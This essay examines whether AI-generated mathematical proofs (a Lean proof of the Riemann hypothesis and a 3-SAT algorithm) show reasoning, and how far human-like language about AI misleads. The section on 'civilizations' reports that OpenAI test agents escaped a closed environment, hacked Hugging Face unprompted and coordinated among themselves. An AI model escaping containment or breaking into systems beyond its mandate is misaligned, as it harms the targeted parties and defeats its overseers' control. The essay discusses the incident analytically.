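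## Do AI's mathematical proofs show that it thinks?

A fluent reasoning trace can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. A proof can be better evidence, because mathematicians can write it in a language that a computer checks, and the check doesn't depend on how human the text looks. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People wrote formal proofs of famous results, such as the theorem that four colors are enough for any flat map, long before AI could find hard proofs.

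### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any number n stays within roughly √n of the number expected if each whole number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language whose checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms of mathematics by fixed rules of logic.

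For example, the expected number of primes up to a million is about 78,627, and the actual number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below √n, which is 1,000. The hypothesis is about every n, so counting primes can't prove it.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code, including around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results proved along the way), and no comments to help a reader. Alpöge published no paper with it. He said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, which is still more than anyone will read.

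Lean can't check whether the theorem in a file is the one people care about. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares it to a calculator, which does the arithmetic correctly even if you type in the wrong equation. For the Riemann proof, volunteers dealt with this problem within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that it was correct.

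People reacted to the proof very differently, partly because they were answering different questions. The checks settle whether the result is correct, but not whether the system reasoned its way to it or whether people can learn anything from it.

### From a correct proof to reasoning

A correct proof doesn't have to come from reasoning. A simple program could generate every possible piece of Lean code, run the checker on each, and stop at the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody would say that this program reasons, but it would never finish. Even with only two choices for each line, a 1,000-line proof would be one of about 10^301 candidates, so something has to pick out the promising ones.

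The Lean checker makes a proof this long much easier to write. A model that got 99.9% of its lines right would have practically no chance of writing 17 million correct lines in a row. With Lean, it can test each lemma separately and retry the ones that fail. If every lemma took 100 attempts, 819,000 lemmas would take about 82 million attempts, which is feasible with enough computers.

Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is useful, and most true statements about numbers are useless for proving the Riemann hypothesis. The part of the work that looks most like reasoning is choosing lemmas that together prove the hypothesis, so it matters whether Claude or Alpöge chose them.

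### How much did the mathematician do?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says many people wrongly think AI did it alone. He describes Alpöge as an exceptional mathematician who guided the work for months. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have done it without him.

This is a good point about who deserves the credit, but weaker evidence about whether Claude reasoned. A doctoral student still reasons even if her supervisor chose her problem and steered her work for years. We need to know how much of the argument came from the guidance.

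*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the work to the right analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate a technique from an easier version of the problem in a setting where it wasn't clear that the technique made sense. This seems to be a new technique or concept, though Marcus wrote that he had not heard of any in the proof. Alpöge admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

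Alpöge works for Anthropic and was clearly dazzled. He writes that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled", which describes how he felt but is very little evidence of how Claude works. His admission that he can't yet explain the argument is better evidence, because he can hardly have supplied its details. His guidance therefore accounts for the direction of the work but not for everything in it.

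Marcus also points out that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people built up over years. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force and turned out to be useful for little else. He may well be right that success in mathematics won't carry over to medicine or business, where no program can check the answers, but someone who reasons well only about numbers is still reasoning. The comparison with brute force is also inexact, because a computer can list and try the few dozen legal moves in a typical chess position, while nobody can list all the lemmas that might be worth proving.

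### An algorithm found without guidance

Another result from the autumn of 2026 tests Marcus's point more directly, because no mathematician guided the model to it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Checking every setting of n switches takes 2^n tries, which is about a million for 20 switches and a trillion for 40.

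In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no method can do much better than this kind of growth. If it is true, each extra switch multiplies the time needed for the hardest lists by at least some fixed factor on average, say 1.1, however many switches there are. Novaknown reports that more than 800 papers assumed this hypothesis or a stronger one.

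Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose average factor approaches 1 as the number of switches grows. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Marcus was writing about the Riemann hypothesis, and he may be right that Claude needed Alpöge for that. But nobody can explain the 3-SAT algorithm by saying that an expert steered the model towards it. People trained the model on human mathematics, and presumably someone gave it the problem, but the model still had to solve it. It can't have copied the answer from its training text, because the problem had been open for 27 years. There are other such cases. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a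 Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

AI companies publicize their successes, and a model may fail at many problems for each one it solves. Such selection matters much less for proofs than for funny pictures, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, correct proof by accident. The failures are evidence of how reliably the model reasons, but they aren't a reason to dismiss the proofs it gets right.

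The sceptic in the earlier invented example began with a 1% belief that a system reasons. If a system that reasons is 1,000 times as likely to find the 3-SAT algorithm unaided as one that doesn't, then seeing the system find it should raise the sceptic's belief to 91%. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but a deflationist who prefers a much smaller one should be able to describe a process that could find the algorithm without reasoning.

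Pattern matching is the obvious alternative explanation, since the model may have recombined techniques from published papers until something worked. But a mathematician who tries known techniques in new combinations, discards the ones that fail and builds on the ones that succeed is working out an answer, and it is hard to see why the same activity wouldn't count in a model. Pattern matching on surface features would be a real alternative to reasoning, but it would not be expected to produce this result.

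Even so, the finished algorithm doesn't show how the model found it. The 14 million tokens of reasoning the model wrote might, although written reasoning can leave out important steps. To be certain, researchers would have to trace the model's internal activity, which is hard even for a simple question about the capital of Texas.

### Aaronson's parrots

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it would hold up. Aaronson had helped Marcus test DALL-E 2 four years earlier. His title was ironic, but some readers took it seriously and complained that "stochastic parrots" was a demeaning term for systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He added a note explaining that the mismatch was the joke.

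The joke is a good reply to people who use "stochastic parrot" to mean that a model can only repeat or reshuffle what it has read, since proving the Riemann hypothesis would require more than that. It is a weaker reply to the original claim, that models produce text without reference to meaning. Lean also checks proofs without reference to meaning, so a defender of the label could say that Claude produced 17 million lines of valid symbols without understanding what a prime number is.

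Bender and Koller made much the same argument about translation, and the same reply applies. If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding, then the claim that it doesn't understand is no longer much of a guide to what it can do or whether it can reason.

### Ball's definition

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had made a more direct argument in September, during a dispute about whether journalists should say that AI thinks. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that AIs "clearly think and understand". He added that if your definition of "think" excludes systems that can autonomously solve Millennium Problems, "it is your definition that is flawed". The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, but Ball was talking about OpenAI's earlier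 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

People do reject definitions in this way. A definition of "bird" that excludes penguins is wrong, because everyone agrees that penguins are birds. But people don't agree that AI systems think, so Ball's example can't show that a definition of "think" is wrong. His opponents could reply that any definition that includes a pocket calculator is flawed, even though multiplying large numbers once took people a lot of thought, so solving a problem that people solve by thinking isn't enough to show that a machine thinks.

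Whether Ball's argument works depends on which sense of "think" he has in mind. If thinking means behaving as a thinker would, he is right, at least about mathematics. If it means having conscious experiences, the proofs are irrelevant. If it means working out an answer by a suitable process, the proofs are strong evidence. They are stronger evidence than correct multiplication would be, because open problems had no known procedure to follow. This is also why the word "autonomously" matters. The Riemann proof doesn't fit Ball's description, because Alpöge guided the work. The 3-SAT algorithm fits it better, although 3-SAT was not a Millennium Problem.

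He also has a fair complaint against anyone who changes the definition of thinking each time a machine meets it. Someone who believes that solving open problems doesn't count as thinking should say what would, before the next result comes out.

### Proofs that people can't follow

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two senses of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a series of valid steps that a machine can check. In the intelligible sense, it consists of ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and use to make further progress. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof makes a result certain, but hold that a genuine proof must be both logical and intelligible. A proof that is only logical gives mathematicians an answer without a solution, like the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives 42 as the answer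 to life, the universe and everything.

They wrote this about the Navier–Stokes result. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede apply the same standard to the Riemann proof. They note that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the main ideas that make it true, so people had little reason to distinguish proving a theorem from understanding it.

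As a standard for mathematics, this seems fair. Mathematicians can decide what they want from their own subject, and many of them want more than a list of true statements. They also apply the standard to people, since a human proof that nobody else can follow is a poor contribution too. Before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the prominent mathematician Terence Tao (2026) similarly warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil that problem as a source of further advances. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that AI companies value technical validity over clarity and understanding. It also says that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct, a claim that is much harder to maintain now that so many independent checkers have accepted the proof.

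Using intelligibility to humans as a standard for thought would be an example of anthropocentric bias. A mathematician who proves a theorem in a private notation and dies before explaining it has still reasoned, even though her colleagues learned nothing. Nor does intelligibility show that something reasons, since a textbook can contain a clear proof without having reasoned at all. De Toffoli and Duede are arguing about what counts as a proof, so they don't need to deny that Claude reasoned. Concluding that an AI wasn't really thinking because its proof isn't a real proof confuses what people get out of the proof with how the system produced it.

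How readable a proof is also depends on how much work people have put into it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results, all of which Alpöge had worked on with AI, by how "digested" they were. One came with a readable proof, another with a paper that still needed a lot of rewriting, and the Riemann proof, the least digested, with only Lean code. The extra work people put into one result would be a poor reason to conclude that the AI had reasoned more about it.

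The Riemann proof is already getting easier to study. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that five days later a team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also produced a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Much of the original length was therefore unrelated to the difficulty of the ideas. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove outright.

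Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the readable written proof published with it. A written proof, like Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59, can explain a correct result by a different route from the one that produced or confirmed it. Mathematicians may still learn from the written proof, but they have to check it separately.

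## Should AI be described in human terms?

How to describe AI is partly a separate question from whether it thinks. Someone who believes that Claude reasoned its way to the 3-SAT algorithm can still object to a newspaper reporting that Claude "wanted" to find it, and people who believe that no machine reasons can still complain that their phone's chess program is "thinking" for too long. In the late summer of 2026, people argued about both questions at once after a podcaster described groups of AI agents as civilizations. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs.

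### How common human terms are

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often computer scientists write about their systems as if they were people. They didn't search for words from a list. Their method takes a sentence about a system, hides the system's name, and has an older language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

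score = log(probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

If "he" and "she" have a combined probability of 6% and "it" has a probability of 3%, the ratio is 2, so the score is above zero. Ibrahim and Cheng counted a paper's abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. Across more than 200,000 papers, the share with anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

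This count is generous, since one sentence is enough. A positive score means only that the sentence resembles sentences about people. It doesn't show that the researchers believed their system was like a person, or that they were wrong to write as they did.

Ibrahim and Cheng worry less about the words than about five assumptions that they think go with them:

- The best way for a model to do a task is the way people do it, for example by reasoning in words.
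- A model has to reason about human values in order to be safe and helpful.
- Tests like those for people, such as exams, are the right way to measure what a model can do.
- A model that behaves as a person might has the intentions a person would have, so that a false statement becomes a "deception".
- Talking to a model is like talking to another person.

The first of these is close to what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, so a researcher who thinks of models as people may underrate them as well as overrate them. But the count can't show that the vocabulary caused the assumptions, because researchers could have picked up both from a field founded to imitate human intelligence. Ibrahim and Cheng also don't want to abolish comparisons with people, which they accept have led to advances such as having models write out their reasoning.

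### Does the wording change what readers believe?

Critics of human terms usually say that they mislead the public. Researchers have tested this, and most of the results so far are null.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two tutoring apps or two drones, and wrote a human-like description and a plainer one for each product. In each pair their 954 participants saw, one product had the human-like description and the other had the plainer one. Participants chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give its users better results. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description.

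One exception came in the first of two studies, where 185 of 323 people (57%) said they would sooner trust the recommender system whose description used words for thinking. But the researchers compared many combinations of product and wording, so a few differences could be due to chance. The null result is more convincing because one of the researchers, Emily Bender, has long opposed such language.

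Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a wider range of opinions. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, with the same content. Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of the edited articles. The questions were about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing helps, and whether AI is good for society.

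The analysis covered 815 people who had passed a reading test, and the wording made no substantial difference to their answers. To check whether anything read in one sitting could change people's minds, the researchers gave 97 of the participants articles warning of catastrophe instead, and these did change their views. Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 op-ed for journalists, that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI. In this experiment, human terms had little or no effect of that kind, although explicit warnings did.

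A third experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), did find an effect. Its 470 participants either watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory.

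These results are compatible because telling people that a chatbot is a companion makes a claim about what it is, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed only the words. They also didn't ask participants whether AI systems think, so the wording could have changed beliefs about that without affecting opinions about jobs or safety testing. An experiment this short also can't measure the effect of years of reading about "artificial intelligence". Still, the evidence is against a large immediate effect, and critics who say that a single mental verb misleads readers should be less confident than they usually are.

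### A chess program and the intentional stance

Suppose you attack a chess program's queen and want to predict its reply. Daniel Dennett described three ways to do this. From the physical stance, you would work out what every transistor will do next. From the design stance, you would read the program's code and follow its search through possible moves, which could take years by hand. From the intentional stance, you assume that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and you ask what it would be sensible to do. This takes a few seconds and usually works. Here, you would predict that the program will probably move the queen or defend it.

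In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) says that the chess program Stockfish doesn't think. But he believes that someone who asks about one of its moves will learn more from hearing that it wants to keep its king safe than from hearing about the arithmetic it performs.

A description can be useful without being literally true. "The sun rises at 6:12" helps people decide when to set an alarm, although the sun doesn't actually rise. "The program wants to win" is useful in the same way. It is almost certainly false if wanting requires a feeling, but literally true if wanting requires only behavior that consistently serves an aim. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has used "want" in the second sense when writing about AI. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, quotes him as saying that he doesn't mean "subjectively felt urges" but outward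 behavior that can reasonably be thought of as fulfilling aims.

Goedecke presents the intentional stance as a way to avoid saying that AIs have "real" intentions. Dennett went further and held that a system whose behavior the stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs.

Treating something as having goals is different from treating it as human. Suppose a chess program lets its queen be captured because it has found a forced win. An observer could in principle predict this by asking what a player with that goal and knowledge would do, but would expect the program to save its queen if they asked what they would do themselves. Cheung similarly distinguishes "weak" anthropomorphism, which uses the likeness to humans for prediction, from "strong" anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect.

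### The dispute over "civilizations"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face without any employee telling them to, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. At the end of August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in what he called plain English in *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026), which describes three secret "AI civilizations" that follow one another over three months. He named two important agents Philip and Alexander, after the kings of Macedon.

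Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that so many people liked the account because the record of what the agents did looked like people talking. The agents had built a kind of message board and wrote to one another in English.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Dwarkesh Patel's account of AI agents "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agrees and reprints most of Seth's post. Seth objects to saying that agents "became giddy with excitement", "discovered" or "naturally assumed" something, or "died trying". He says agents are lines of code that don't feel, assume, think, want or figure anything out, and that they do what their code specifies, "just as water finds its way down a slope".

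Seth is right about the giddiness. The agents sometimes wrote in capital letters, but a model trained on human text would do that whether or not it felt anything. He also has a good case against "died", since the word suggests that something was alive. But his list includes words unrelated to feelings. After a lot of trial and error, the agents got in through a security flaw that nobody had known about. "Figured out" is the normal English for that, and a person can use it without implying that the agents experienced anything. Seth moves from "they do not experience anything" to "they do not figure things out" without arguing that figuring things out requires experience.

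The comparison with water also overlooks that nobody had the information to predict what the agents would do, whereas anyone with a map of the slope can predict where water will go. No programmer wrote code telling the agents to start a message board. The code runs a network whose weights came from training, so "they do what their code tells them" is true in a sense but explains very little about their behavior.

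Another critic, the investor Jared Kubin, said that the agents had "literally just" written text files and directory names to a shared drive. That description is useful to anyone setting the drive's permissions, but it leaves out what the text said. It would also fit a gang that planned a robbery in a shared document, and a detective would want to know what the gang wrote.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, objected to such language the day before Patel's account appeared. She was replying to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that agents had shown "self-sacrificing" behavior toward the group. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to stay scientifically and philosophically rigorous and to replace loaded terms like "suicide" with alternatives such as "agent shutdown", according to *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026).

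This is good advice about "suicide", which brings despair to mind. "Shutdown" conveys too little, because it covers both an agent that an engineer switched off and an agent that took a step it had predicted would end its own run. If the records show the second, a rigorous description should make that clear, and could say that the agent did something it had predicted would end its run and help the others. That is longer than "sacrificed itself", but it doesn't imply that the agent valued its existence. Some people doubted that the agents had given anything up, since the agents may have been about to stop running anyway.

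Patel defended himself in an addendum, which Wright (2026) quotes at length in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He wrote that if he met an alien species that behaved like this, he would call its collective a civilization. He saw no value in refusing to talk of intention, motivation and collaboration when the behavior is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". This is a reasonable defense of those three concepts, but it doesn't justify "giddy" or give enough support for "civilization". People normally use that word for societies with cities, laws and generations of children, and over a thousand programs coordinating their attempts at a test could equally be called a crew or a mob. Patel also relies on the agents having called themselves a "collective", which is weak evidence because they learned their vocabulary from us.

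Henry Shevlin, who had by then also joined Google DeepMind, warned of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as tools will imagine them as "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". An engineer who thinks of an agent as a tool may check that it can do its job but forget to ask what it will do if the job turns out to be impossible.

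People's employers don't fully explain their views. One commentator suggested that Google's staff see AI as normal technology while Anthropic's humanize it, but Hurley points out that Kasirzadeh and Shevlin both work for Google DeepMind. People at OpenAI disagreed too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls AI a tool, while a researcher known online as roon thinks picturing "guys living in computers" will prepare people better for the future.

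### Do human terms predict better?

roon's claim is about prediction, and Goedecke develops it. He lists four things that happened during the hack. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, agents worked on tasks that helped only the group, a hierarchy of planners and workers emerged, and some agents argued or refused to cooperate. He says that "AIs are broadly human-like" explains all of this at once, while someone who thinks of AIs as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each item.

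But he explains these events after they happened. People cooperate and refuse to cooperate, and they form hierarchies and rebel against them, so he could have said the agents behaved like people even if all of them had cooperated, or none had. "Human-like" is useful for prediction only if it rules something out. Grzankowski and colleagues made the same complaint about the claim that a model "only predicts the next word".

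Goedecke cites forecasts from both sides. He says that the side that sees AI as human-like "arguably" predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents in a 2009 essay, "Bayesians vs. Barbarians". But chatbots trained on trillions of words didn't exist in 2009, so the essay can't have based the prediction on their resemblance to people. For the other side, he cites a spring 2025 podcast that mocked the idea that agents would work at all, which was a bad forecast about ability. Goedecke admits in a footnote that the comparison is partly unfair, because an AI could be very capable without being human-like.

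His general expectation has a better record than those two examples suggest. A year before the hack, he argued that models trained on human text would tend to act in human-like ways, and they did write messages, ask for help and divide up work. This is good evidence against the view that a model is a passive tool, but it does less to support his view over others that also treat the training text as important.

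Shalizi and Farrell (2026) describe AI agents in their title as "self-enacting storybooks of human culture." Goedecke replies to people who say that a parrot trained on human writing would naturally act like a human that they already agree with him without realizing it. But the two views can lead to different predictions. Characters in stories sacrifice themselves for the group far more readily than people in offices do. If agents behave more like characters in adventure stories than like employees, the storybook view is the better guide. Researchers could test this by putting agents in situations where fiction and surveys of real behavior suggest different outcomes, and recording the predictions in advance.

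Human terms also lead to some wrong predictions:

- A person would hardly go to such lengths for an unimportant test, so we might expect an agent to give up as well. The agents kept going. Cheung writes that OpenAI had trained them to be very persistent and that an estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Someone who knew those two facts and ignored the human comparison would have made the better forecast.
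- A person who can decode a simple cipher can usually do it whether the message is ordinary or strange. Ibrahim and Cheng cite research by McCoy and colleagues, who found that models' failures depend on how probable the examples and tasks are. They recommend designing tests around the task a model was trained on, because tests designed for people would miss such failures.
- If a person says that they added two numbers by carrying the one, they probably did. Claude said so and had used another method.
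- A clear request in ordinary conversation is usually enough for a colleague. With language models, people often get better results from structured prompts that they would never use with each other.

The intentional stance seems to predict agents better than anthropomorphism does. It helped to ask what the agents were trying to achieve and what they knew, whereas asking how a person would feel in their position was more likely to mislead. Their training was often the best guide to what they would try to achieve.

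### The AP Stylebook

On 23 September the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted a reminder telling journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand," it said. Landymore collected the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball replied with his argument from mathematics. Shevlin pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving, and wrote that a style guide should be able to distinguish "using words from believing things".

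All three critics work for AI companies, which benefit when people think highly of their products. This is a reason to check their arguments but not to reject them. Rozenshtein's argument is sound. The AP gave a factual reason for avoiding "thinks", and that reason covers four different claims. It could have said instead that readers will disagree about what the word means, which would have been ordinary advice about clarity. There is little evidence that any model feels, but much better evidence that some models work things out, which is one meaning of "think". Following the AP's reminder will help reporters avoid some bad sentences, but readers who take it as a finding will believe the question has been settled.

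Shevlin's comparison is weaker than it looks. Readers of a film review know that Optimus Prime is fictional, so they don't conclude that a truck can grieve. Readers of a news story about a chatbot have no similar cue against taking human terms literally, and many are unsure what chatbots can do.

These objections don't undermine the AP's advice on what journalists should do. *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an October column by Anika Collier Navaroli in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that they should explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect. Reporters can do this whatever they believe about machine thought, but the advice is harder to follow than it sounds. In July, NPR had published an Associated Press report under the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026).

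Navaroli makes fun of "gone rogue" by applying such language to a child in her family, who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by working out that the password was a surname and a room number. Did this agent "escape containment", she asks, or was it just a child with good pattern recognition and a lot of motivation? The joke is effective against melodramatic language but less effective against mental terms, because the child had thought about the password and wanted to play a game.

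### One sentence, three ways

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) describe a method for writers who want to avoid human terms altogether. A writer should notice the human term, find an alternative and practise it until it becomes a habit. They sort the terms into categories, including thinking, emotion, communication, agency, human roles, and names and pronouns. The replacements describe what people build a system to do or what they use it for, and make a person the subject of the sentence where possible. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". "Speech recognition" becomes "automatic transcription", and "artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation".

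Some of the replacements Bender and Inie propose are improvements. "Automatic transcription" is as short as the original term and more informative. Others lose information. They replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output", but an insult is also an undesirable output, and the new term omits that the problem was a confident falsehood. They replace "goal" with "success condition", which fits winning at chess but not protecting the king, which the program does along the way. For "AI agent" they propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because the acronym sounds unpleasant. This term is no more neutral than the old one, since it pushes readers in the other direction.

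According to Cheung, one agent in the OpenAI test concluded that it couldn't do its task, noticed that other agents were using the same store of software files, and left a message there. Here are three ways to report this event, the last in the spirit of Bender and Inie's method.

| Version | What it asserts about the agent | What it asserts about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent wanted help, so it asked the others." | It had an aim, and the aim explains the message | Nothing |
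| "After failing at its task, the agent wrote a request for help where other agents could read it." | It did one thing after another, in a certain place | Nothing |
| "OpenAI ran software that output text requesting help to storage that its other systems used as input." | It produced text of a certain kind | OpenAI ran it |

The first version is the strongest claim, so it is the easiest to prove wrong. If the agent wanted help in Gowers's sense, it should have used a good answer when one arrived and looked elsewhere if none did. But some readers will also take this version to mean that the agent felt desperate. The second version avoids this problem but doesn't explain the message, because it would be equally true of an agent that wrote the request by accident and ignored the replies.

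The third version is accurate and is the only one that mentions the company. But readers couldn't tell from it that the message was connected to the agent's failure, which someone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know. It also still contains the word "requesting", and without some word for communication, readers couldn't tell what the text was.

A writer can combine the advantages: "OpenAI let its agents write to shared storage, and one that had failed at its task used it to ask the others for help." This sentence names the company and describes what the agent was doing, and its only human term is "ask". A writer worried that readers will misunderstand "wanted" can also explain the word once and then use it.

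### Do human terms let companies off the hook?

Many critics care most about responsibility. Seth's first objection to Patel's account was that it distracts from OpenAI's lax testing. The economist Christian Catalini told people to "follow the money", since competition gives the labs an incentive to neglect security. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the argument to law. A statute that says "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a program that produces a score and the official who chose to act on it. The paper suggests replacing "AI verifies identity" with wording that names the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match.

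This is good advice for people who draft laws, because a court has to know whom to hold liable. It also helps people who buy software. A contract that specifies the lighting and an acceptable error rate is much more useful than one that requires a system to "see an apple".

Describing AI in human terms and leaving out the company responsible are separate problems. "A misconfigured server permitted unauthorized access" has no mental verb, yet it names no one involved. "OpenAI's agents wanted the answers, and OpenAI failed to contain them" has a mental verb and still blames the company. Goedecke makes this point by imagining that a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face for their summer project. Nobody would need to argue that interns have no minds in order to blame OpenAI. The law has long held people responsible for what their employees and dogs do, even though both have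 desires of their own.

The word "responsible" adds to the confusion. In the report that NPR published, OpenAI says that two of its models were responsible for the attack, and a few lines later Hugging Face learns that OpenAI was responsible. Applied to the models, the word can mean only that they carried out the attack, while applied to OpenAI it suggests that the company has to answer for it. A company that wanted to avoid blame could exploit the double meaning, and a reporter can prevent this by writing that the models "carried out" the attack.

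Hou and colleagues tested this worry. They described mishaps, such as a customer finding a restaurant closed because its chatbot gave the wrong opening hours, and asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible they were. Human-like wording in the articles participants had read made little or no difference to the rankings. But the ranking question reminded participants that a developer existed, which a headline about rogue models may not do, so the experiment doesn't cover the most worrying case. Researchers could compare four headlines about the same event, with and without a mental verb and with and without the company's name, and ask an open question about who was at fault. If leaving out the name affects the answers more than adding the verb does, journalists should worry more about naming the company.

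Even if human terms did shift blame, that would be a reason to choose other words, not evidence about whether models think. Alongside its advice on drafting, Brookings states that AI systems have no intent or understanding, but the advice doesn't depend on this claim or support it. Seth warns that saying agents want things may distract people from poor security and encourage campaigns for AI rights, but a true statement can also have bad effects. He also warns that we risk misunderstanding why the agents did what they did. This reason does bear on whether the description is true, and only evidence about the agents can show whether he is right.
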